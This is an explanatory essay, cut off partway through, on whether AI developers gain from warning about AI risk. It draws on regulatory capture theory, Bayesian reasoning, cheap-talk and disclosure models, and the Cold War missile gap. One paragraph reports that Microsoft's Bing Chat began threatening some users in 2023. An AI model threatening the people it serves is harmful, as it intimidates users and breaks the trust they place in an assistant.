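# Do AI Developers Gain from Alarm about AI, and Does It Distort What They Say?

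## Who gains from alarm about a technology, and how

AI developers are the companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of these companies have warned for years that the technology they sell could do enormous harm, up to the extinction of humanity. Critics say such warnings are good for business because they advertise how powerful the product is, and because frightened legislators may write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Defenders reply that the people who give the warnings believe them, that many scientists with nothing to sell agree, and that frightening customers is a poor way to make money.

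This dispute matters because outsiders depend on developers for much of what they know about the newest systems. If self-interest distorts what developers say about risk, governments will prepare for the wrong dangers, or for none. A company may exaggerate a danger that makes it look important and keep quiet about one that would embarrass it.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and both companies went on building and selling it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI might escape human control and kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company, backed him up and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Richard Seymour, who recounts the episode in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls such warnings "a strange publicity gambit"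 for an industry. He also gives the usual explanation from people inside the companies, that if conscientious developers hold back, worse ones will build the technology first. That would explain why people who believe the warnings keep developing AI, but it leaves open whether the companies also benefit from the warnings. Answering that question requires some theory, most of which economists and political scientists developed by studying trucks, oil and liquor.

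### Small groups and the rules they seek

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, explained why people with a common interest often fail to act on it together, contrary to what economists had long assumed. A farmer who wants a tariff on imported grain will enjoy the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the farm lobby, and his dues alone will not decide the vote, so he keeps his money. This is less of a problem in small groups, where each member gets a larger share of the gain. Suppose lobbying for a rule costs $1 million and the rule is worth $50 million to an industry. If the industry has five equal firms, each stands to gain $10 million, and any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. If it has a thousand, each stands to gain $50,000, and none would pay for it alone. Large groups can still organise, but they need what Olson called selective incentives, which are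 rewards or penalties for individual members, such as a union's control over who may work.

Olson thought business lobbies so well in democracies because most industries contain few firms. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than twenty members. Frontier AI is even more concentrated. A handful of developers have very large stakes in any AI law, while the people a bad law would harm (users, workers, would-be competitors) are many and scattered. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects the largest technology companies to shape the AI rules that lawmakers write to constrain them.

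People who cite Olson tend to omit two qualifications that matter here. He thought single industries were strong on matters of special concern to themselves, such as a tariff on one metal, but much weaker on questions that divide a whole nation, because there they meet other organised groups. Whether machines might endanger everybody is plainly not a special concern of one industry. He also noticed that in a small group the member with most at stake tends to bear the burden while the others benefit without contributing, which he called the "exploitation of the great by the small" in *collective action* (Olson, 2008). If one developer's warning persuades the world that AI in general is powerful, its rivals share the benefit but it takes the ridicule alone. On Olson's reasoning, a developer therefore has only a weak motive to raise alarm for the good of the industry, and a stronger one where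 the alarm serves a rule or a reputation that its rivals cannot share.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under and shape it for their own benefit. According to ProMarket (2021), the Stigler Center's magazine, he drew on Olson's conclusion that compact groups of producers will out-organise consumers. An industry may seek cash subsidies, control over who enters the market, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. The drawback of cash subsidies is that every newcomer can claim a share. Control of entry avoids this problem, and Stigler supposed that every industry with enough political power would seek it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed in any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938.

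The case of his that comes closest to AI concerns trucks. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, and the respectable reason was damage to roads. Stigler suspected that railroads, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, had a hand in the limits. He tested the idea with an equation:

weight limit = a + b × (trucks on farms) + c × (average length of rail haul) + d × (share of roads with a good surface)

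Farmers wanted heavy trucks. Railroads feared trucks less where hauls were long, so he expected looser limits there. The effects of farming, haul length and road quality all ran in the direction he predicted. Together they accounted for half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where the effect of road quality was not statistically significant. Some of the plainest evidence was in the rules of Texas and Louisiana, which allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the trains.

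A rule can have a sound public reason and still be worth money to somebody. The economist Sam Peltzman has made this point against cruder readings of Stigler. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives his examples, which are the proofs of safety that the US Food and Drug Administration demands for new drugs, which big companies can pay for more easily than small ones, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks closed. The AI counterpart would be a licence, or a compulsory safety test with a high fixed cost. Alarm about AI supplies the public reason for such a rule, and that reason may be sound.

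Stigler's thesis has well-known weaknesses. A later essay in ProMarket objects that "as a rule" is far too strong, that he wrote of "the industry" as if its members agreed, and that his theory fits poorly with the consumer and environmental laws of the 1970s and with the deregulation of airlines and trucking soon after he wrote. The objection about disagreement within an industry matters most for AI, because a developer that sells access to a model on its own servers wants different laws from one that publishes its model for anyone to download. Stigler himself saw that politics often favours smaller firms. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent. AI bills that apply only above some threshold of cost or computing power also favour smaller developers. People now call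 the steering of regulation towards the interests of the firms it is meant to restrain "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase.

What Stigler left out was the part that morality plays. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, supplied it in 1983, when he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. He had joined the government in 1976 ready to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise many of them already knew it, and some of the businesses he thought he was rescuing from costly rules were afraid he might succeed. His explanation was the Sunday closing law. Baptists support a law that shuts the bars on Sundays because they think drinking wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support it because it shuts their competitors for a day.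 The regulators are content too, since the law is easy to administer. Yandle thought such arrangements most successful where they could attach themselves to a real public concern. (In 1999, in Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he called the idea "perhaps novel but crude", which seems about right.)

Yandle's story is easy to misuse. Nobody in it lies, since the bootlegger can stay silent about the evils of drink, and his profits have no bearing on whether drink is harmful. The story also depends on who escapes the law. The bootlegger likes Sunday closing because he can keep selling while legal sellers close, and he would take a different view of a law that put more police on the back roads. So anyone who casts a developer as the bootlegger, as David Sacks did with Anthropic when he was the White House's adviser on AI, needs to explain which rule the developer wants and how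 the developer would get around it. The comparison is also difficult because Yandle's two parties were different people, whereas in an AI company the same person may both believe in the cause and benefit from it.

### Officials, activists and critics

Governments have interests of their own. William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department, argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget, since pay, staff and standing grow with it. The bureau knows its own costs, which are mostly unknown to the legislature. In his simplest model, legislators will pay aQ − bQ² for a quantity Q of the bureau's service, which costs cQ + dQ² to produce. The public does best where the value of one more unit equals its cost, at Q = (a − c) / 2(b + d). The bureau expands until its budget only just covers its total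 cost, at Q = (a − c) / (b + d), which is twice as much, unless legislators stop valuing additional units before that point.

Niskanen later conceded that officials may care more about money they can spend freely than about the total size of their budgets. In Yandle's account, regulators want to avoid mistakes, awkward enforcement and trouble with legislators, so they prefer simple rules and have no particular reason to welcome alarm. Niskanen's reasoning implies that a body like the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, has a motive to find dangers, while Yandle's implies that it has a motive to keep its work manageable. Both motives seem plausible, and theory alone cannot settle which is stronger.

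"Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" (1999), by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, describes how a fear spreads through a population. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and each time someone voices a fear, examples come more easily to the next person. Some people then repeat the fear because they take others' belief as evidence, and some because doubting it in public would make them look callous or foolish. Kuran and Sunstein called people who deliberately start this process "availability entrepreneurs". One of their cases was Love Canal, a neighbourhood beside a chemical dump in New York State, where in their view publicity drove public fear, and then federal law, well beyond what the health evidence supported.

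A developer is unusually well placed to start such a chain, because listeners may reason that if even the makers are frightened, the fear must have some basis. But a belief that spreads this way can be true, and reassurance can spread in the same way.

Scholars of security studies worry more about experts with secret information than about the public. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, who edited a 2009 volume on American foreign policy after the September 11 attacks, use "threat inflation" for attempts by elites to raise more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. Chaim Kaufmann argued in 2004 that open debate failed to correct the official case for invading Iraq largely because the administration controlled the intelligence and chose which parts to release. A developer with an unreleased model is in a somewhat similar position, because it knows things about the model that nobody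 else can check and decides when to publish them. The comparison has limits, since other companies usually build something similar before long, and outsiders can then examine that.

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, turned the suspicion on the critics. His word "criti-hype" means "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", in the definition quoted in Jacobin. A scholar who warns that a new system will control minds or abolish work has accepted the vendor's claims about what it can do, and gives them free publicity. In a later piece, summarised in Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained that academics who denounce technological harm go on to study fashionable inventions that hardly anyone uses yet. Seymour and a podcast episode introduced in Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, among others,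 have since extended the word to the companies' own warnings.

A claim about a technology's power is hype only if the technology falls short of it, so calling the claim "criti-hype" assumes something about the technology that has to be shown. Seymour sees this and argues for the assumption. He writes that a language model is a fixed function with no goals of its own, so it cannot form the hostile aims that the story of extinction requires. If he is wrong about that, the charge of criti-hype fails, at least against the claim about extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records the complaint of researchers who worry about catastrophe that "criti-hype" is one of several insults their opponents use in place of arguments.

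### How alarm could pay, and what it could cost

Together, these theories suggest half a dozen ways in which fear of AI might benefit a company that makes it, but each could also harm the company.

| Channel | How alarm could pay a developer | How the same alarm could hurt it |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | They infer power from danger and pay more for a share | They fear a ban or a ruinous lawsuit and pay less |
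| Buyers | Companies and armies want the strongest system available | Cautious customers wait, or choose something duller |
| Rules | Fixed costs of testing and licensing weigh more on smaller rivals | Legislators aim the rules at the largest developers, or forbid the product |
| Official advice | Ministers consult the company and hear its preferred remedy first | Officials who believe the warning take decisions out of its hands |
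| Recruits | Able people want to work on what matters most | Others refuse to join, or resign in public |
| Attention | Future disaster crowds out present harms | Hostility spreads to AI as a whole, down to the local data centre |

Seymour's argument relies mainly on investors. He suggests that a technology that could destroy everyone also seems to deserve an unprecedented share of society's money. This is psychologically plausible, but alarm attracts investors only if they believe that the system is powerful and doubt, or at least don't act on, the claim that it is too dangerous to sell. Much the same is true of buyers. So alarm helps a company when it presents the danger as large, some way off, and manageable in the right hands, preferably the company's own. A company that announced that its current product was injuring its customers would get none of the benefits listed in the table.

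Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that talk of extinction drew politicians' attention away from harms that could lead to costly regulation. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation that studies automated decisions. Tobacco companies met bad news by asking for more research, he writes, and even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, but AI executives took the new approach of talking it up. In early 2023 European politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, which threatened the companies with costly duties under the EU's AI Act. By September the President of the European Commission was repeating the language of extinction and praising voluntary rules that the companies had designed. Some months later, by his account, she pushed to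 water down much of the Act. He adds that no executive who signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause in training then paused. Elon Musk, who signed it, founded xAI that year.

The order of events fits the charge, but it also fits other explanations. ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022, and politicians might have started talking about extreme risks without prompting from executives. The alarm also led to rules that the companies can hardly have wanted. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act had no special duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, but the law the EU adopted in 2024 does. If extinction talk was a plan to escape regulation, it partly failed. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that there was a plan. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it, and that politicians and journalists found it easier to relate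 to than statistical bias.

Bristow and colleagues report the charge that talk of existential risk helps recruit staff for the corporations that cause present harm. They say people in the field fundamentally disagree about whether AI companies benefit from attention to existential risk at all.

Alarm about a technology can also hurt its developers. After the accident at Fukushima in 2011, the German government decided to close every nuclear plant in the country, and the last ones shut in 2023. Nuclear companies that had spent decades playing down the danger understood that public fear could hurt them. A developer that advertises the danger also takes on a legal risk. In a negligence suit it matters whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and a chief executive's speeches about catastrophe would help to prove that the company could. Data centres need planning permission from towns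 whose residents already object to the noise and the power bills, and warnings that AI might end the world give those residents another reason to object.

Whether the gains outweigh the losses probably depends on the company and the moment. A start-up that needs investors and researchers, and has few customers to lose, mostly gains from alarm. A company with large contracts, shareholders and data centres under construction has much more to lose.

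### Those who profit from calm, and other sellers of alarm

If a financial interest is a reason to doubt warnings about AI, it is also a reason to doubt reassurances, and companies with a good deal of money at stake benefit from reassurance. A chip maker loses sales when governments restrict exports or cap computing power because they consider AI dangerous. A company that releases its models for anyone to download, as Meta has done, cannot recall them, and a law that held it responsible for whatever strangers did with them would hurt it badly. Venture capital firms own shares in the start-ups that licensing would burden most.

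*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples of people arguing that AI regulation should wait for more evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that lawmakers should leave existing rules alone until they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Seventeen researchers wrote an article asking for a high standard of evidence before any far-reaching policy, and five of them, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta, had commercial ties that the article did not disclose. Casper and colleagues think such arguments resemble the calls for more evidence that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used to delay regulation. They ask readers to tell a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco from a 2024 letter by members of Congress against a Californian AI bill, which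 is hard to do. But people who honestly think the evidence is thin would write the same way, and Casper and colleagues themselves warn against judging everyone on that side by a few quotations.

Developers also sometimes benefit from less alarm. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web search, began to threaten some of its users. Microsoft patched the fault but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had gone wrong. A company can therefore have a reason to raise alarm about AI in general while keeping quiet about its own failures.

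Groups other than AI developers also gain from alarm about AI. Charities that work on AI safety raise money from donors who fear AI. Evaluators, the organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, have more work when governments and developers think such abilities likely. Security vendors sell protection against AI-assisted attacks, and a lurid attack helps them sell it. Academic critics and journalists gain attention. Olson thought his theory was of little use for philanthropic bodies, whose members seek something other than their own benefit. But he also cited Max Weber's observation that an organisation may outlive its purpose because some official makes a living from it. If the danger a safety charity worked on turned out to be imaginary, its staff would still have a financial reason to keep the charity going.

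### Deceit, motivated reasoning and selection

"They only say that because it pays" can mean different things, and people who say it seldom specify which. It may mean that the speaker knows the truth and says something else. Deception of this kind makes headlines, and it is the hardest to sustain over time in a company of thousands, where staff write things down and fall out with one another. Proof would normally be a private document that contradicts a public statement.

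Someone who gains from alarm may also have talked himself into believing it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda, who reviewed the experiments in 1990, concluded that people reach the conclusions they want only to the extent that they can find reasons they consider respectable. That is a weak restraint when evidence is thin, as it is on the long-run risk from AI. A researcher with shares in an AI developer can find respectable reasons to think that AI is tremendously powerful and that his own company is the safest place to build it, and he can sincerely believe both. An investor can just as sincerely find respectable reasons to think the whole matter is overblown.

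Selection can shape what AI developers say even if nobody is biased, because it affects who ends up in a position to speak. People who think AI is a passing fad seldom join a frontier developer, and people who think it is nearly certain to kill everyone seldom stay. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 of 100 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5 percent, 30 put it at 10 percent, and 10 put it at 60 percent. If the 60 work on something else and the 10 refuse to take part, everyone left at the company will sincerely say 10 percent. That is twenty times the median estimate of the original 100, but close to their average of 9.3 percent. So selection need not push the typical statement far from the average opinion, but it can hide how much researchers disagree.

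Companies also select which messages to promote. A press office will help publish some of the things employees sincerely believe and not others. Seymour calls Hubinger's statement "officially sanctioned, even approved", yet says he does not doubt the good faith of Hubinger or Coxon. These judgments are consistent, because selection can make a company's statements, taken together, lean one way even if every speaker is sincere. A speaker's sincerity is therefore weak evidence about whether they do. Comparing the statements with the views of people who never joined the company, or who left, would be more informative, though those people have stakes of their own.

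## How far to believe a warning from someone who gains by it

A listener usually cannot tell whether a speaker with something to gain is lying, has talked himself into his view, or got his job because he already held it. For deciding what to believe, this matters less than one might expect. The listener needs two figures: how likely the speaker would be to give the warning if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, combines them with the listener's earlier opinion:

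chance of danger after the warning = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance the listener gave the danger before hearing the warning, h is the chance that the speaker warns if the danger is real, and f is the chance that he warns if it is not.

Suppose the danger is real in 10 percent of situations (p), and a speaker warns of it in 90 percent of those (h). A speaker with nothing to gain might still raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the harmless situations, through honest error. In 1,000 situations, the danger is real in 100 and he warns in 90 of them. It is absent in the other 900, and he warns in 90 of those too. A warning from him should therefore raise the listener's belief in the danger from 10 to 50 percent. If he instead profits from alarm and warns in 80 percent of the harmless situations, he gives 90 true warnings and 720 false ones, and a warning from him should raise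 belief only to about 11 percent.

That is still an increase, though a tiny one. A warning counts as evidence against a danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is absent. A company might be such a speaker if it talked about faults its product lacks in order to hide the ones it has. But this is a much stronger accusation than saying the company gains from alarm, and it needs its own evidence.

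It is a fallacy to dismiss a claim because of the speaker's motive alone. Whether an AI model could help somebody build a weapon depends on the model, not on the developer's share price. The motive raises f, the rate of false alarms, so it is a good reason to give the warning less weight. But someone who concludes that the danger is imaginary also discards the 10 percent chance he had given it for reasons unrelated to the speaker, and a 10 percent chance of something terrible may be well worth acting on. Motive also matters only as far as the listener is relying on the speaker's word. Others can check a proof or a repeatable experiment, whoever paid for it.

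With the same numbers, a listener who thinks the speaker is equally likely to be honest or interested should end up at 18 percent after a warning, which is much closer to 11 than to 50. Suspicion alone therefore removes most of an honest speaker's credibility. Silence from an interested speaker is more informative than a warning, since it cuts belief from 10 percent to about 5. By the same logic, a warning from someone who profits from calm deserves a lot of weight.

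Repeated warnings add less than people tend to assume. If ten speakers who gain from alarm warned independently, belief in the danger would rise to about 27 percent, but speakers who share a motive are not independent, and the tenth may add almost nothing. One positive result from an outside test would raise belief from 11 percent to 50 percent if the test were eight times as likely to come up positive when the danger is real as when it is not.

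All these figures are invented. Nobody has measured how often AI developers raise false alarms, and nobody can yet do so for dangers that are years away. People who disagree about a developer's honesty are often disagreeing about f, for which they have little evidence.

### What survives when talk is cheap

Bayes' rule takes the speaker's habits as given. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked what habits a self-interested speaker would adopt if the listener knew about the interest and allowed for it. They studied cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot check.

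In the simplest version of their model, the severity of a danger is a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The speaker knows t and the listener does not. The listener chooses a level of precaution y and loses (y − t)², so she wants y to equal t. The speaker loses (y − t − b)², where b is his bias, so he always wants b more precaution than she does. With a bias of 0.1 and a severity of 0.3, she would choose 0.3 if she knew the truth, and he would want her to choose 0.4.

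Exact figures cannot survive between these two people. If she believed them, he would report 0.4 whenever he saw 0.3. But vaguer words can survive. Suppose he says only "low" or "high", and the dividing line is at c. On hearing "low" she chooses the middle of the lower range, c/2, and on hearing "high" she chooses the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. He will keep to this code only if, when the severity is exactly c, he doesn't mind which word he uses. His preferred precaution, c + b, must then lie halfway between her two responses:

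c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b

With a bias b of 0.1, the dividing line falls at 0.3. The listener takes precautions of 0.15 or 0.65, and a speaker who sees 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's MIT course (2024) gives the rule for larger vocabularies, which is that each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. Three words would need ranges of L, L + 0.4 and L + 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale, so only two words are possible with this bias. When b reaches 0.25, the dividing line falls to zero, so the speaker can convey nothing and the listener does best to ignore him.

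"High" covers everything from 0.3 to 1, which makes it much vaguer than "low". A speaker who wants somewhat more alarm than is warranted is tempted to call a middling case "high". He resists only if the word also covers cases so extreme that the listener would react more strongly than even he wants. He can therefore be fairly precise about small dangers, but when he says "serious" he could mean anything from moderate to catastrophic. For a speaker who wants less alarm than is warranted, the pattern is reversed, and "safe" is the vague word. An AI developer might have the first bias when it talks about the future of AI and the second when it talks about a fault in a product it is selling.

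The sender in this model isn't lying when he says "high", because the listener knows exactly which range the word stands for. The professor makes this point in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model, in reply to a student who suggests that the sender lies part of the time. With a bias of 0.1, the two words reduce the listener's expected loss by 63 percent compared with hearing nothing. Wolitzky notes that, with losses of this kind, the sender is also better off when more information gets through. A company whose warnings everybody discounts therefore has a reason to make itself easier to believe.

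It is doubtful how well any of this applies to AI, mainly because the listener in the model knows the speaker's bias, b, exactly. People disagree about the size of b for AI developers, and even about its sign. The result about "high" is also fragile. In *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, Pei (2015) studied a speaker who chooses what to find out and gives up some of his payoff to do so. Pei showed that a speaker with an upward bias may then be more precise when he recommends a larger action. This matters for AI because developers choose which tests to run on their own models.

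A speaker who wants as much alarm as possible, whatever the facts, conveys nothing by rating how severe a single danger is, but he may still be believable when he compares two things. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants to make a sale but doesn't care which good he sells. If he tells the buyer which is better, she has no reason to doubt him, and in the example the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. A developer that wanted attention for any danger could likewise be trusted to say which of two dangers was closer, provided that both brought it the same attention. The argument fails if one of them would also bring a lawsuit.

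### Costly acts and checkable facts

Employers face a similar problem when they hire, because every applicant claims to be able. Michael Spence's answer, for which he shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics, was that people can show what they know about themselves through acts that cost them something. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) sets out the idea. In the usual example, a degree tells an employer something even if the student learned nothing useful, because studying is harder for less able people. The condition for such a signal to work is:

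cost of the act if the claim is true < gain from being believed < cost of the act if the claim is false

A large sacrifice does not always show that a company believes its own warning. Suppose a developer says a model is dangerous and keeps it off the market, giving up $100 million in sales. If the danger is real, releasing the model would also have led to $70 million in lawsuit costs, so holding it back costs only $30 million overall. If the danger is imaginary, holding it back costs the full $100 million. When the warning earns the company $50 million in publicity and goodwill, holding the model back pays only if the company believes its claim, so doing so is good evidence that it does. If the warning earns $150 million instead, holding the model back pays either way and proves little.

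A sacrifice that is equally large whether or not the claim is true does not meet Spence's condition, but it may still have some value as a signal. The economists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks studied speakers who can publicly burn money, and *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2005) extends their work. Burning money can let a speaker communicate more, since he will do it only when being believed is worth that much to him. Whether or not a sacrifice meets Spence's condition, it is evidence of what the company believes, and the company may be wrong.

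Facts that outsiders can verify are more credible. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed speakers who can withhold a fact but cannot fake one. Imagine ten developers who all want to look safe, each with a different audited safety score from 1 to 10. The developer with a 10 publishes it. Listeners then assume that the silent ones average 5, so everyone with a score above 5 publishes too. That lowers the average among those still silent, so more of them publish, until only the developer with a 1 has no reason to. Listeners who understand this will assume that a silent developer has the lowest score.

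What a developer's silence implies depends on what it wants people to think. Listeners should suspect that the results it withheld were bad if it wants its model to look safe, or unimpressive if it wants the model to look formidable. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a buyer a chart in which one model has the lower lifetime cost. A careful buyer will wonder about the charts the salesman didn't show.

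The argument holds only if listeners know that the speaker has the fact and publishing it would do no harm. Details of an unrepaired software flaw would help criminals, so a developer can have a legitimate reason to withhold them, though it could still show them to an examiner sworn to secrecy. Listeners must also be alert. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated decision-maker who understands a speaker's interests may learn the truth without hearing a rival speaker, while a naive or ill-informed one may not learn it even from several competing speakers. Competition can make up for some of the naivety if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, which is one reason to include both critics and developers in the same hearing.

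More recent theory also suggests that speakers benefit when others can check their claims. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender who gathers information secretly and has limited ability to misreport it. The receiver is as sceptical as possible, yet learns everything the sender found out. The sender benefits when her claims are more verifiable, much as she would if she could bind herself in advance.

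Most of what companies say falls between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and proof. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik treats these as the two ends of a range, with lies that carry some penalty in between. A chief executive's interview is close to cheap talk. An S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public, is well away from it because investors can sue over false statements.

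### How figures drift upward without a lie

Estimates can exaggerate a danger even when nearly everyone involved is honest. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, examined estimates of what online crime costs. Researchers often produce these by asking a sample of people how much they have lost and scaling up the answers. If 1,000 people stand for a population of 200 million, each reported dollar adds $200,000 to the total. One respondent's unverified report of a $50,000 loss therefore adds $10 billion.

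Respondents can understate a loss by at most its true amount but can overstate it without limit, so mistakes in a survey of losses don't cancel out. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft reached about 5,000 people, and the researchers threw out two answers that would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it. The commission's published totals were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. Florêncio and Herley doubt that identity theft fell and rose like that.

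Reports are less reliable when the event is rare. If 1 percent of people have suffered some crime and another 1 percent habitually make things up, as many as half the reports may be invented. Victims may also be more likely than others to answer a survey about the crime, and if they are five times as likely, the crime will look about five times as common as it is.

Honest methods can produce figures that differ by a factor of a thousand even when nobody has a vested interest, so a security vendor can quote the one it prefers without inventing anything. Claims from 2009 and 2010 about the yearly value of cybercrime ran from $560 million, from a Cisco employee, to about $1 trillion, which AT&T's chief security officer gave in testimony to a US Senate committee. Both companies sold security services, so commercial interest alone does not predict which figure a speaker will choose. Florêncio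 and Herley may also have had an interest, since they worked for Microsoft, whose software criminals attacked, and smaller estimates would have suited the company. But their employer hardly matters, because anyone can redo their multiplication.

They advise readers to ignore any survey that doesn't disclose its method, and any that gives an average without the median, the answer of the person in the middle. The same precaution makes sense for surveys about AI. If 99 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent and one puts it at 99 percent, the average is about 2 percent instead of 1. If that one expert had answered zero, the average would have fallen only to 0.99 percent. The lone expert may be right, but a reader should know that one person's answer doubled the average.

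### Five tests

These ideas suggest five questions to ask about a warning or reassurance from an interested party, concerning gain, history, cost, outside checks and consistency. The answers can't be added up into a score, because only the outside check bears directly on the danger. The other four help a listener judge how far to trust the speaker.

A speaker gains from a warning if it leaves them better off, on balance, than they would have been had they kept quiet or said something milder. A single benefit, such as publicity, is not enough to show this. The comparison also has to be about the particular claim rather than alarm about AI in general. Employees and founders can gain when their company loses, or lose when it gains.

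A speaker's history can show whether he said the same thing before he had the stake. If a researcher published a warning ten years before he owned shares in an AI company, the shares can't be where he got the idea. He may still have been wrong then, and he may have had other things to gain, such as grants or fame. His beliefs may also have led him to the company, which is the selection effect again. A warning that first appears along with the stake is more suspicious, although new evidence may have appeared at the same time, particularly if the speaker's own work produced it.

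What a company loses by issuing a warning is informative only when compared with what it would lose if the claim were false. A company loses almost nothing by signing an open letter, whether the claim is true or false. It also loses little by postponing a product for a few weeks if the product was not ready anyway. Inviting hostile experts to test the claim, with freedom to publish, is a better signal, because a company that had made the danger up would expect them to expose it.

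An outside check needs a tester with no stake in the result, and such testers are hard to find. The tester may depend on the developer for access or fees, and government testers may have the budget motive that Niskanen described. It helps to know who chose the tests and whether the tester could have published an unremarkable result. Even an independent tester adds nothing by running a test that would come up positive whether or not the warning was true. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) showed that an expert's message may become less informative when the listener has information of her own. Governments that build their own testing teams could therefore find that developers tell them less of substance. For some claims, such as a forecast of human extinction, no decisive test exists yet. That leaves the listener with little more to go on than before,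 but it is not evidence against the forecast.

A speaker is consistent if it tells the public, legislators and investors the same thing. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends the cheap-talk model to several listeners. Suppose a company wants legislators to think a danger is greater than it is, by 0.3 on the earlier scale, and wants investors to think it is smaller by the same amount. Each bias exceeds 0.25, so neither group can believe what the company tells it in private. If the company cares equally about both groups and must make one statement that both will hear, the biases cancel and it has no incentive to lie. Some differences in what audiences are told are innocent. A share prospectus, for example, lists remote risks that no one would put in a speech. But a company that tells legislators a danger is close and tells investors it is remote has misled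 at least one of the two groups.

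## Two earlier alarms: the missile gap and the ozone layer

The effect of self-interest on a warning is easier to judge once we know whether the warning was true. In two American cases from the Cold War, somebody stood to gain from alarm, and the alarm turned out to be false in one and true in the other. In the late 1950s the US Air Force warned that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach America, which was a reason to buy more missiles for the Air Force. In the 1980s DuPont, the largest maker of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support limits on them at a time when it hoped to sell the replacements.

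### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That autumn it launched the first two artificial satellites. American intelligence agencies combined their views in secret papers called National Intelligence Estimates, where any agency that disagreed could add a footnote. In December 1957 they warned that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Eleven years later, Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, called this the greatest overestimate of the period in a review for the agency, which is included in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

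The figure of 500 reflected what the Soviets could do, not what they probably would do, but this distinction was lost in public debate. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Critics of President Eisenhower compared possible Soviet numbers with planned American ones, which the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* describes as comparing apples and oranges.

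Estimates made over the next two years moved the dates back somewhat. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history from inside the CIA, recounts how evidence of a slower programme was already arriving. In November 1958 a panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft expected the Soviets to make 20 to 30 more test flights by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, the Soviets had made only 15. The panel concluded that they were moving at a "deliberate" pace and not rushing, though it still thought they might have as many as 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962.

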